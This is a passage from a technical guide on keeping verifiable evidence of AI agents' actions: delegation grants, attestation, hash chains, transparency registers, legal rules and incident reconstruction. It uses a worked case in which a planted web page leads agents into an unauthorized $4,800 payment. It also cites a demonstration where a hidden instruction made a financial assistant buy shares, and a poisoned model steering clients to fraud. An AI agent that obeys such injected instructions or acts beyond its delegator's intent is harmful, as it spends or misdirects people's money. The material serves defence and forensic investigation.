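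The checks also don't keep a running total. C could make ten payments of $480, and each would fall under a $500 limit. A could also give the same authority to several agents, since Asor lets the company decide whether to limit how many receive it. If Priya meant $500 for the whole order, a system that tracks the total has to enforce that limit, such as the service that makes the payments.

A chain can also be valid when the root grant exceeds the authority of the person who issued it. If company rules let Priya approve only $300, a root grant for $500 would still pass. CoSAI wants delegated authority to stay within the delegating person's own permissions. To check this, the investigator needs the company's record of what Priya was allowed to approve that day.

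Asor's draft expires on 7 March 2027 and has competitors. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts a similar chain in a web request's header and also has the verifier check every link. Asor added support for minimum values after Hassan pointed out that an earlier version lacked them, and hopes the draft will converge with several related ones. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to a person.

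### A signature from the person

In Asor's format, the first signature belongs to a trusted root, which might be the employer's server. If so, the chain can show that the server gave A a $500 limit, but not that Priya asked for it. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the person sign the first grant.

Nelson raises the familiar concern that the operator, the company that deploys the agent, keeps the only record. The operator can also change the agent's instructions later without the user noticing.

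Under Nelson's protocol, the operator shows Priya its instructions for the agent and the proposed permissions. She reviews them and signs a delegation receipt, which contains the allowed and forbidden actions, a time window and a digest of the operator's instructions. The receipt then goes to an append-only log, which returns a trusted timestamp and a proof of registration. The agent may not act before that proof arrives. If the employer later claimed that Priya had approved different instructions, their digest would not match the one in the receipt.

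The receipt shows that someone with Priya's private key signed those permissions. It doesn't show that she read them carefully, and Nelson warns that an operator could tire users out with constant approval requests until they stop reading them. A thief with her key could also sign in her name, so Nelson recommends keeping the key in hardware to reduce that risk. The arrangement also depends on the employer having no copy of the key, which an investigator should check if the company's IT department set it up.

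When A delegates to C, A creates a receipt with narrower permissions and signs a link from it to the parent receipt. Priya doesn't have to sign again. The verifier checks the new receipt against its immediate parent but only counts the receipts further up, to enforce a maximum depth. If C delegated to another agent, a verifier could accept that agent's receipt even if C's receipt granted more permissions than A's. An investigator has time to check every link and should do so.

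The required permission fields hold pairs of operations and resources, such as "write" and a named account, so Priya's $500 ceiling would need to go in another field. Nelson has working prototype software, but its hardware attestation is still simulated. The current draft expires on 15 December 2026.

### What to keep for a later check

Asor's eight checks will fail if an investigator runs them the next morning. The fifth fails because the grants have expired, and the sixth needs a signature that C made during the original request. The investigator has to repeat the checks as of 14:07, which is possible only if the company saved the right material.

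| Item | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Every grant in the chain, byte for byte | Reformatting a grant changes its digest and breaks the link to its child |
| Public keys, with records of who held each one and when | A signature identifies a key, and other evidence has to connect the key to Priya or an agent |
| The presenter's signature for the request | A new signature would show only who holds the key now |
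| The revocation list the verifier used, with the time it was fetched | To find out what the verifier knew when it allowed the action |
| The policy in force, in full, with its version | Somebody may have changed the rules or the supplier list since |
| The exact action approved | A grant covers a range of actions, and one approval may cover only one |
| The verifier's decision, including refusals | Refused attempts can reveal what an agent was trying to do |

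Nelson recommends replacing signing keys at least every 90 days, while receipts signed with the old key remain valid for their stated period. Nelson's receipts contain the public key, which makes the signature easy to check but does not establish whose key it was. To identify the owner, the company needs its own dated list of keys and their owners.

Revocation involves two times: when somebody withdrew the authority and when the verifier learned of it. Suppose Priya had withdrawn the authority at 14:05, but the payment service was still using a revocation list from 13:50 when C paid at 14:07. C would have acted without authority, although the service followed its rules. If the company kept only the current list, the investigator could not tell whether the service had used an outdated list or ignored a revocation it knew about. In Nelson's protocol, the log's timestamp determines when a revocation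 took effect, and actions before it stay valid. By default, verifiers may use revocation data up to an hour old.

Revoking A's grant doesn't necessarily revoke C's. CoSAI recommends that revocation spread to everything below the revoked grant, while Asor leaves this to local policy. Nelson lets whoever revokes a receipt choose whether the revocation spreads, so the investigator also needs a record of that choice.

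Approvals for single actions should have their own record. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, describes a receipt that shows an authorized person approved a particular action exactly once. The party that starts an action may not approve it, and nobody can reuse an approval after it has been used or refused. A receipt for one $480 payment would not cover a second $480 payment, even though both would be under Priya's limit.

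Stored grants can be misused while they are still valid. Asor's grants are useless without the holder's private key, but an OAuth token may be a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. The company should encrypt stored bearer tokens and limit who can read them until they expire. The bill of execution should already contain each grant's digest, which links the grant to its steps in the run.

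### Instructions with no token

People usually delegate to agents in ordinary language. Priya might type, "Reorder printer parts from approved suppliers, up to $500, by six." That message is evidence of what she wanted, but a verifier can't check a payment against it because it's unclear whether the $500 limit applies to each payment or to the whole order, and whether it includes delivery.

Nelson bans natural language from the permission fields because a phrase like "manage email" doesn't settle whether the agent may delete messages. Someone or something therefore has to turn Priya's sentence into a grant, and that step can introduce an error. If A's model wrote the grant, it could have dropped the supplier rule before B read the planted page.

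Nelson suggests deriving permissions from a trial run. The agent attempts the task in a sandbox with no real access, and the software records everything the agent tries to use. The user then reads a plain-language summary and signs what they approve. For Priya's order, the company should keep her message, the summary she read, the grant she signed and a note of who or what did the translation. If the summary limited payments to approved suppliers but the grant allowed payments to anyone, the investigator would know where the restriction disappeared.

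Agents often instruct each other in plain language. If agent A writes "get three quotes" to agent B without sending a grant, B uses its own rights to fetch pages. An investigator can cite the message as evidence that A made a request, but should record that no grant existed instead of inferring one from the wording. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar gap in the Model Context Protocol, where a tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision behind it.

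### Standing authority

Some agents work for months without new instructions. Priya might tell agent A in January to reorder toner whenever it runs low. By October she may have moved to another department, and everyone may have forgotten that A is still spending on her authority.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a stolen token. CoSAI wants companies to avoid permanent, broad permissions, and Asor recommends that the last grants in a chain expire within seconds or minutes. But if the software renews grants automatically, one issued five minutes before a payment in October could still depend on consent given in January. The company should record the original consent, every renewal and the last time a person confirmed the arrangement. In Liu and colleagues' format, an identifier can refer to the original consent so an auditor can retrieve it later.

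Nelson recognizes that a receipt can stay valid after the company suspends the user's account, so an optional field holds a digest of the user's roles and permissions at signing. A verifier that has the current roles can detect that they changed. By default, the verifier still allows the action and only flags that the user should reauthorize it. For payments, an employer would probably want the stricter setting, which blocks the action. An investigator who finds the flag should ask whether anyone acted on it.

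### Delegation between organizations

The bank may have no reason to trust a chain that Priya's employer created. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a service that receives an agent from another organization typically has no prior reason to trust that organization's identity provider, no way to verify that the chain is legitimate, and no shared vocabulary for permissions. For example, the employer might use "payments.create" for one transfer, while the bank's "transfer" permission also covers standing orders.

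In one approach, proposed by Liu and colleagues, the employer's server would send its signed delegation records to the bank's server, which would check them and issue its own token. An investigator would then need both sides' records to find out whether the bank's token preserved the $500 limit. If only the bank's token survived, the limit might appear never to have existed.

The employer may also prefer not to reveal which agents it uses or how it organizes them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to handle a chain, including full disclosure, partial disclosure and disclosure of the current actor alone. If the employer hides the earlier agents, the bank has less evidence of its own, so the employer should keep the full chain itself.

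Work on these problems is at an early stage. Reece (2026) is still setting out the problem and its requirements in an individual draft, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*. A bank that wanted to accept delegation chains today would have to agree on a format with each business customer, which is hard to justify for one purchasing team.

### A valid chain used for the wrong purpose

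Attenuation limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still act against the delegator's wishes within those limits. Suppose an approved supplier had planted an instruction to order $480 of parts that nobody needed. C's payment would pass all eight checks, because Priya had authorized payments of that size to that supplier. Nelson calls this a gap between authorized scope and authorized intent.

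Attenuation doesn't limit influence either. B has no authority to pay anyone, but B can persuade A, through its report, to have C pay. CoSAI lists a related threat, in which two agents together perform an action that neither could perform alone. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security research group Unit 42. A financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, and the research agent hid an instruction in its reply. The assistant bought ten shares, while the user saw only a news summary. The assistant had permission to trade, so checking its permission alone would not have stopped the purchase.

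Some designs try to include the purpose in the grant. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) describes a token that binds each action to a verifiable user intent and, optionally, to a workflow step. If Priya's workflow had a step "pay for the parts quoted in step 2", a payment outside that step would stand out. But the payment for unwanted parts might still fit the step if B had included those parts in its quotes.

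Nelson's receipts can instead list the sources whose instructions an agent may follow, such as the user but not a web page. The verifier rejects actions from any other source. But it checks this only if the request labels the instruction's source, so an unlabelled request gets through. A truthful label could also be misleading. C received its instruction from A, so "agent A" would be accurate even though the planted page had shaped what A asked for.

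A valid chain therefore shows that C was allowed to make that kind of payment. Whether Priya would have wanted this particular payment depends on her message and on what the agents read.

### Which check fails in Priya's case

Suppose the employer had used Asor's format, with an individual identity for each agent. A's grant limits the chain to two grants, so B and C cannot delegate further.

| Holder | Parent | Allowed operations | Limits | Expires |
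|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (signed with the root key) | Read web pages, make payments | $500 per payment; company's supplier list | 18:00 |
| B | A's grant | Read web pages | Same limits, which have no effect on reading | 14:30 |
| C | A's grant | Make payments | $500 per payment; company's supplier list | 14:30 |

At 14:07, C asks the bank to pay $4,800 to Northgate Parts. C uses its own service credential, which the bank accepts for any payment from the account. The bank does not request or receive the delegation chain. The next morning, the investigator retrieves the grants of A and C and applies the eight checks to the payment.

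| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Signatures | Pass |
| 2. Parent digest | Pass |
| 3. Depth | Pass: the chain has two grants |
| 4. Attenuation | Pass: C's grant is no wider than A's |
| 5. Time | Pass: both grants were in force at 14:07 |
| 6. Possession of the key | No evidence, because the bank never asked C for a signature |
| 7. Revocation | Pass: the saved list shows neither grant as revoked |
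| 8. Permission | Fail: the amount exceeds $500, and Northgate Parts is not on the supplier list |

The eighth check fails twice. The chain was sound, and Priya's limit had reached C intact, but C had broader rights of its own at the bank, and the bank considered only those. CoSAI's rule about the last service in the chain is meant to prevent this failure.

Other faults would cause different checks to fail. If A had believed B's report and added Northgate Parts to the supplier list in C's grant, the fourth check would fail because C's list would contain a supplier that A's did not. If C's grant allowed $5,000, the fourth check would also fail, and the investigator would need to find out who had signed the grant. If B had tried to make the payment with its own grant, the eighth check would fail because that grant only allowed B to read.

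The employer can use delegation chains before banks support them. *Proof of Execution* requires the payment service to hold the only bank credential for the record to be complete, so the employer would first have to cancel C's own credential at the bank. The payment service could then run the eight checks before each payment and save the results. With this setup, it would have refused to send Northgate Parts $4,800.

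## Preserving the three records as evidence

The morning after the payment, Priya's employer might hold a bill of execution for agent C, an attestation result for C's machine and a chain of grants leading back to Priya. Each record could be genuine but belong to a different payment. The employer has to show that all three concern the same payment, then store them so that nobody can change them unnoticed before an investigator, an insurer or a court reads them.

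### One digest for one action

The simplest link is an action digest, a digest of a short description of the action, which the company puts into every record. For C's payment, the description might be:

```json
{
  "id": "C-0418/call-7",
  "type": "payment",
  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "payee": "Northgate Parts"
}
```

If two programs wrote these facts in a different order or with different spacing, their digests would not match. Schrock (2026) reports in *Authorization Evidence Chains* that the more mature drafts on agent receipts all solve this with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for turning equal data into identical bytes. Schrock also bans numbers with decimals, so the amount is stored as text. The identifier matters because two payments of $480 to the same supplier would otherwise have the same digest, and one approval could appear to cover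 both.

C's bill of execution can include the action digest in its entry for the tool call. The other two records usually exist before the action, so linking them to it takes an extra step. C's grant covers any payment up to $500 and can't contain the digest of one payment, but C can sign the digest with the private key that matches its grant. Morrow and Sogomonian point out in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* that current attestation frameworks establish that a system is trustworthy at one time, but not that it performed a claimed action. The security chip in C's machine can partly address this by signing the action digest with a fresh nonce, as in Sokolov's tests with outcomes. If the payment's reference field has room for 64 characters, the employer should also include the digest there so that it appears in the bank's own record.

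Other drafts apply the same idea to particular records. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) ties a decision to allow or deny an action to the exact bytes of the request. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) adds a digest of the agent's memory at the time of the decision. An investigator could then discover that C made a permitted payment because of a memory that the software had quarantined as untrustworthy. Rampalli warns that a reference to a record is only a claim until somebody retrieves the record and checks it.

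### Genuine receipts for different actions

Without a shared digest, somebody can present genuine receipts for several actions as if they concerned one. Suppose a manager wants the insurer to believe that C's payment was authorized, and sends it these documents:

| Document | Signature | Action it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's approval | Valid | $480 to an approved supplier, at 11:20 |
| Permit from the policy service | Valid | The same $480 payment |
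| Bank's confirmation | Valid | $4,800 to Northgate Parts, at 14:07 |

An insurer that checks only the signatures would find an approval, a permit and a completed payment. Schrock calls this a cross-binding attack, and proposes a file format and a checking procedure to defeat it. The file contains one description of the action, the receipts, and a requirement such as "human approval AND policy permit". The verifier works through five steps:

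1. Deny if a required part of the file is missing.
2. Compute the action digest, and deny if the file states a different one.
3. Check each receipt with the verifier for its type. A receipt counts only if it is valid and its own action digest equals the computed one.
4. Test whether the receipts that count satisfy the requirement.
5. Deny if anything unexpected goes wrong.

Priya's approval and the permit both fail the third step if the manager's file describes the $4,800 payment, because their digests match the $480 payment. The verifier denies the claim and reports that both receipts cover a different action.

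Who sets the requirement is just as important. In the draft's first version, the verifier took the requirement from the file, so a manager with only a delegation receipt could have written "delegation" and passed. Schrock has since given priority to a requirement from the party that relies on the answer, here the insurer. The insurer should use brackets to group the terms, because the verifier gives AND and OR equal precedence and evaluates them from left to right. It treats "approval OR permit AND delegation" as "(approval OR permit) AND delegation", which always requires a delegation. Most programming languages would accept the approval alone.

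The draft has built-in verifiers only for human approvals. The insurer would have to supply its own for grants, attestation results and bills of execution, and the overall result can be no more reliable than the weakest verifier. Schrock's demonstration software rejects a spliced file, and versions in three languages give the same results on a shared set of tests, although all three come from one project.

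An approval also needs a link to what happened afterwards. In Schrock's optional effect attestation, the party that carried out the action signs the approval's identifier and a digest of the observed effect. If Priya approved $480 and the effect was $4,800, comparing the two records would reveal the difference without access to anyone's systems. The attestation is still a claim by its signer. Another optional record gives the times at which a person received, viewed and approved a request. If Priya approved every request within a second of opening it, the insurer might doubt that she read any of them. However, the company's own software records those times.

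### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Once the records agree, the company has to show that nobody has changed them since. A hash chain works like a security chip's measurement register, so each record's value depends on every record before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record i)

The first record uses a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. Suppose C's log has seven records and the payment is the fifth. If somebody changes the amount, h(5), h(6) and h(7) all change. Anyone who kept the original h(7) can detect the change.

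Somebody who controls the whole file can recompute h(5), h(6) and h(7) after the edit and produce a new chain with no visible fault. Signatures on the records don't stop the employer from doing this, because it has the signing key. Deleting the last three records is even easier, because the first four still form a valid chain without any change to their values or signatures.

Both tricks fail if the employer has already lodged h(7) with somebody else. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, makes the same point about an operator that signs two versions of its chain and shows each to a different reader, which only an outside witness can expose. A company that lodges the latest value at midnight could remove a 14:07 payment at any time that afternoon, so it should lodge the value for each payment immediately.

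A long chain is slow to check, because a reader has to recompute every value between an old record and the latest one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. For four records r₁ to r₄:

a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)

e = H(a || b), f = H(c || d)

root = H(e || f)

To prove that r₃ is in the tree, the holder supplies d and e. The reader hashes r₃ to get c, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the root. (Real systems also add a marker byte before each hash so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.) Each doubling of the tree adds one digest to the proof. A tree of one million records needs at most 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With 32-byte SHA-256 digests, the proof takes up at most 640 bytes.

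A second kind of proof shows that entries have only been added to a register. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, an IETF standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, gives an example in which six digests connect a tree of 20 entries to a later tree of 104. If somebody had changed or removed one of the original 20, no such proof could exist. The standard also defines the receipt that a register issues, which contains a proof and the register's signature on the root. A reader computes the root from the record before checking the signature, so a valid signature can't be paired with the wrong record.

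### When a register shows two histories

A transparency service is an append-only register run by somebody other than the agent's operator. The IETF published a standard for such services in June 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The architecture, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), is designed mainly for statements about software, such as SBOMs, but a service can register any signed statement.

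To register a statement, a client first identifies itself to the service. The service checks the statement's signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to the register and returns a receipt. The policy is also an entry in the register, and the service must use the latest version, so an auditor can repeat the checks that applied when the statement was registered. Anyone can verify the receipt offline with the service's public key.

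The service could still try to deceive people by showing them different registers. Suppose its owner wants to help Priya's employer. The service shows the bank a register of 500 entries that includes C's payment, and shows the insurer another register of 500 entries, with a harmless record in place of the payment. Each register is valid by itself, and every receipt matches the register its reader was shown.

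The bank and the insurer can expose the deception by comparing the signed roots. Two different roots for a register of 500 entries prove, under the service's own signature, that it showed them different registers. If the insurer's copy has 520 entries, the insurer can ask for a proof that those 520 extend the bank's 500, and the service won't be able to produce one. Laurie described this comparison for Certificate Transparency, an earlier system of public registers for website certificates. The new standard forbids conflicting versions of a register, but readers enforce the rule only if they compare roots. The employer can also register each statement with two unrelated services, which would then have to collude to deceive readers.

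Birkholz and colleagues also note that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement, which may be false. Issuers can leave some statements unregistered, so the same paper advises readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. Entries may not appear in the order in which issuers signed them. If a service's signing key is stolen, the service may roll its register back to an earlier point and issue new receipts, so the employer should keep its own copies of the old ones.

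### A register of agents' actions

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts this architecture to agents. The operator, here Priya's employer, signs a record of each action. An evidence custodian runs the register and must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. This seems to rule out the bank and the insurer. Auditors, regulators, insurers and business partners read the records later and must be able to check them without the operator's help.

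Each "material action" produces a single AgentInteractionRecord. Material actions include payments, contracts, access to regulated data and changes that are hard to undo.

| Part of the record | What it contains | For C's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent, software and model versions, operator, signing key | "agent-C" and the versions it ran |
| Authority (optional) | Person, delegation references, token scopes, limits | Priya, two grants, $500 and approved suppliers |
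| Input and outcome | A digest of each, and one of five outcome states | "completed" |
| Tool calls | Tool, digests of input and output, time, whether the call wrote anything | The bank transfer |
| Links | Parent record, workflow, references in other systems | A's record, T-88, the bank's transaction number |

B's visit to the planted page would probably not count as material, so the employer has to keep B's bill of execution elsewhere and link to it. There is also no field for an attestation result, but the list of references to other systems could hold the result's digest.

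The hash chain runs separately for each agent:

content hash = SHA-256(record)

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash || previous chain hash || time of action || agent's identifier)

These values are in a signed header outside the record, so the custodian can check the chain without reading about the payment.

Before admitting a record, the custodian checks that it has the right format and a valid operator signature, and that it continues the chain with the next number. The action must come before its capture, and the operator must submit the record within 300 seconds of capture. This limit makes backdating harder, but it could also cause evidence to be lost. If the connection to the custodian fails for ten minutes after C pays, the custodian must reject the record of the payment, because Emirdag specifies no exception for outages. The next accepted record would take the rejected record's number,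 so the register would show no gap. The employer should save each rejected record with its error message and register a later statement explaining what happened.

Someone who checks a record afterwards follows four steps:

1. Hash the record and compare the result with the content hash.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the values in the header.
3. Verify the operator's signature.
4. Confirm that the record's number is one higher than the previous record's.

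An investigator should also compare the previous chain hash stated in the header with the chain hash of the preceding record, because the second step uses the header's value without checking it. The investigator should verify the custodian's receipt too, since none of the four steps does so and the receipt is the only part of the evidence that the employer couldn't have made alone.

Payment records must also contain a redaction receipt. When the operator removes a sensitive value before signing, the receipt records the name of the field, the digest of the original value, the rule that required the removal and the time. Priya's employer could remove the supplier's account number and later show the original to a court, which would hash it and compare the result with the digest in the receipt. But the draft uses a plain digest, and a short account number is as easy to guess as a payment amount.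 Toraman allows a keyed hash for such values, so outsiders can't test guesses without the key.

The weakest point, which Emirdag acknowledges, is collusion between the operator and the custodian. Together they can invent, suppress or change records, and readers who have only that custodian's receipts won't notice. If one company plays both roles, there is no protection against tampering. Emirdag's draft was an individual submission and expired on 15 October 2026.

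### Who should hold the records

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a company's agent that renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a correctly authenticated request but not what the employee asked for, because the log that would show the employee's request belongs to the company. Priya's bank would be in the same position.

| Holder | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
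|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Has everything, including prompts and web pages | Can delete or rewrite its copy | Full content |
| A separate custodian | Has no stake in the dispute | Receives only what the operator submits | Digests and receipts |
| The counterparty, such as the bank | The operator can't change its copy | Has its own interests and deletes on its own schedule | The request as it arrived, and the effect |

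For most companies, a sensible arrangement uses all three, with the operator keeping the full content, the custodian keeping digests, and each counterparty keeping the record it would normally make. The employer then gives up little privacy and would need the help of two other organizations to falsify the payment's history.

The operator's copy should be in write-once storage, where files can't be changed or deleted until a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's S3 Object Lock, for example, even the account's most powerful user can't delete a locked file early, but closing the account still removes it. An important file therefore needs a second copy in an account that different people control. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends that the harness have a credential that can add records but not read, change or delete them. The store must also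 be out of reach of the agent's tools, so if C can write to the company's storage through a file tool, its records should be somewhere else.

The model provider holds a fourth copy of some of the evidence, but often keeps it only briefly. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default for its API is to retain data for 30 days, and it retains none for customers with zero-retention terms. If an auditor found C's payment in a quarterly review, the provider's log of the call might already be gone, and the auditor could not compare it with the harness's log. The employer should find out its provider's current terms before any incident, and ask the provider to preserve the relevant requests on the day it discovers one.

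### Signatures that outlast their keys

Companies replace their signing keys regularly, and Emirdag requires it at least once a year. Old records must remain verifiable after a key change, so each change becomes a record in the chain, and the custodian keeps the old public key.

If somebody steals the employer's 2026 signing key in 2029, they can sign a false record and date it 2026, and the signature will look exactly like a genuine one. The employer can defend its real records by showing that they existed before the theft, but it needs a date from somebody else to do so. Under the IETF's Time-Stamp Protocol, a company sends a digest to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. A receipt from a transparency service can serve the same purpose if it includes the time of registration.

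The timestamp authority's key will also expire, and hash functions weaken with age. Under the IETF's Evidence Record Syntax, a standard from 2007, the company renews a timestamp by obtaining a new one that covers it before the old one becomes unreliable. If the hash function is becoming weak, the company has to hash the original data again with a stronger one, which is possible only if it still has the data. Somebody has to be responsible for renewals, because a timestamp can't be repaired after it lapses.

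### Full content, digests and erasure

The employer has to keep the full text of some items, such as the page B read, because a digest can't recreate them. That text is a target for attackers, and where it includes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies. People can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. Exceptions include legal duties and legal claims, so the employer could probably keep the records of the $4,800 payment while it was in dispute. Keeping every routine run for ten years in case one of them mattered would be much harder to justify. An append-only register can't delete entries, and Emirdag leaves erasure to whoever runs the register, so personal data should stay out of it from the start.

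Names and account numbers are easy to guess and check against plain digests, so the company should hash each item together with a long random value, called a salt, and put only the digest in the register. The company encrypts the item and its salt and places the encrypted file in write-once storage. To erase the item, it destroys the encryption key. The chain and the receipts remain valid, but nobody can read the item or test a guess. This works only if the company never stored the item unencrypted elsewhere, such as in a backup or a debugging log. Each item also needs its own key, because if one key covered the whole run, an erasure request from one supplier's employee would destroy the evidence about everybody else.

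Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence, so the company should require approval from two people for each erasure, keep a record of it, and suspend erasures for any run under investigation.

Even digests reveal information when collected in large numbers. The headers in Emirdag's design show which agent acted and when, so a competitor with access to them could estimate how many payments a company makes. Steele and colleagues warn that a receipt can disclose the size of the register. If the register contained only breach notices, each receipt would reveal how many notices came before it.

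### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the companies that use the system monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the system. Other law, particularly on personal data, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires.

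| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under EU product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

These dates reflect the July 2026 amendment. An agent that screens job applicants would very likely be high-risk under the Act, but one that orders printer parts probably would not, so Priya's employer may have no logging duty under it. Companies also lack final guidance on reporting serious incidents. The European Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the July 2026 amendment, lists the final version as unpublished.

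In a US federal court, the employer would first have to show that its records are what it claims they are. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence let it do so with a qualified person's written certificate instead of a witness at trial. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and the certificate must state that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate must state that a process of digital identification confirmed the copy, usually by checking that the digests of the original and the copy match. In both cases the employer must give its opponent reasonable written notice before the trial and a chance to inspect the records and the certificate.

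The saved copy of B's web page would fit Rule 902(14) well. The bill of execution needs a Rule 902(13) certificate, which is harder to write because someone has to vouch for the recording software. Test results, version histories and a record of past faults would support the certificate.

A certificate settles only whether a record is authentic. The opponent can still argue that the record is irrelevant, incomplete or wrong, or that it contains hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. For example, the log may have perfectly recorded B's report that Northgate Parts was an approved supplier, but the report was false. Li and Xia similarly distinguish whether a record is authentic and unchanged from whether it is sufficient for a decision, and say that neither determines its legal effect.

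### A drill with an old run

A company can test whether its records would withstand this scrutiny by restoring an old run before it needs to. Someone who did not build the system should do this on a separate machine, with no access to the agents, using only the stored files, the public keys and the custodian's receipts.

1. Choose a run at random from at least six months ago, and include one with a payment.
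2. Retrieve the bill of execution, the attestation file and the grants. Note how long it takes and whose help it needs.
3. Decrypt the stored content, hash each item and compare the digests with the bill.
4. Recompute the hash chain, and compare its latest value with the one lodged outside the company.
5. Verify the custodian's receipt, and obtain a proof that today's register extends the one from that day.
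6. Repeat the attestation and grant checks as of the time of the action, with the keys and policies then in force.
7. Compute the action digest and look for it in all three records.
8. Compare the payments in the bill with the bank's statement, in both directions.
9. On a copy, change one digit of an amount, delete the last record, and swap in an approval from another run. Each change should make a check fail.

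The ninth step matters because a checker that accepts everything would pass the first eight. The company should treat any missing item as a fault to fix, even if the rest of the run verifies. The missing item might often be a decryption key or a policy version that somebody deleted in a routine clean-up.

Most companies can store everything at modest cost. The estimate below uses invented but plausible figures for a company with 1,000 agent runs a day.

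| Item | Assumption | Size per run |
|---|---|---|
| Text new to each step | 40 steps of 8 KB, each piece stored once | 320 KB |
| Other fields for each step | 40 steps of 1.5 KB | 60 KB |
| Web pages as received | 10 pages of 200 KB | 2,000 KB |
| Attestation file | Quotes, event logs and policies | 100 KB |
| Grants, approvals and receipts | All agents in the run | 20 KB |
| Total | | 2,500 KB |

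At 2.5 MB a run, the company would add 2.5 GB a day, or about 913 GB a year. With two copies and 12 months' retention, it would need about 1.8 TB of storage. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the bill would level off at around $37 a month, excluding retrieval charges and the custodian's fee.

Web pages make up 80% of the total, so a company that wanted to save space could start by dropping their images. If the harness saved the whole conversation again at every step, the text would grow from 320 KB to about 6.6 MB a run, and the total storage would be three and a half times as large.

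## Reconstructing an incident step by step

At 09:00 the next morning, a clerk checking the company's bank statement finds a $4,800 payment to Northgate Parts, which is not on the supplier list. An investigator then works through eight steps. A mistake in an early step often goes unnoticed until a later one, so the table gives the usual sign of each mistake.

| Step | Common mistake | How it shows |
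|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop further loss | Somebody restarts or deletes an agent | Its working memory is empty, and the security chip's restart count has gone up |
| 2. Copy and hash what exists | Somebody opens or edits the originals first | Files have modification times later than the incident |
| 3. Verify signatures, sequence and gaps | The investigator checks only signatures | Every check passes, but the bank lists a payment that the bill of execution lacks |
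| 4. Re-check attestation evidence | The investigator uses today's reference values | The only mismatch is in a component the company has updated since |
| 5. Verify each grant | The investigator checks the grants as of now | Every grant appears to have expired |
| 6. Join events into one graph | The investigator links events by time alone | An effect comes before its cause, or an event has two possible causes |
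| 7. Test rival explanations | The investigator stops at the first one that fits | A fact remains unexplained, such as the amount |
| 8. Report the findings | The investigator states a guess as a fact | A reader can't find the record behind a sentence |

### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun start by establishing what the investigator has access to, because this limits every later step. Full access ("white-box") includes the model's weights and training data. Partial access ("grey-box") covers deployment records such as logs, prompts and tool calls. An investigator with no inside access ("black-box") has only the system's inputs and outputs.

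| Phase | Full access | Partial access | No inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, all logs | Logs, prompts, document stores, tool calls, settings | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Digests and signatures of weights and datasets | Snapshots of stores and settings that keep changing | Transcripts and the reported model version |
| Analysis | Comparing weights with a good copy; tracing behaviour to training data | Matching logs; testing how an injection could have arrived; rerunning some parts | Probing the system, or a substitute model |
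| Reporting | A causal account that others can reproduce | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction | A description of behaviour, with low confidence |

In one example, a financial firm's assistant steered clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm finds that the entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but not whether the fault is in the model or its inputs.

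The provider has also since updated the model, so the regulator may be testing a different system from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a behaviour and the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

Priya's employer, like the firm, has partial access and needs the bank's cooperation to see the bank's log. In practice, access is often patchier than the three levels suggest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe their process as a first scaffold, which nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

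### Stopping the loss without destroying evidence

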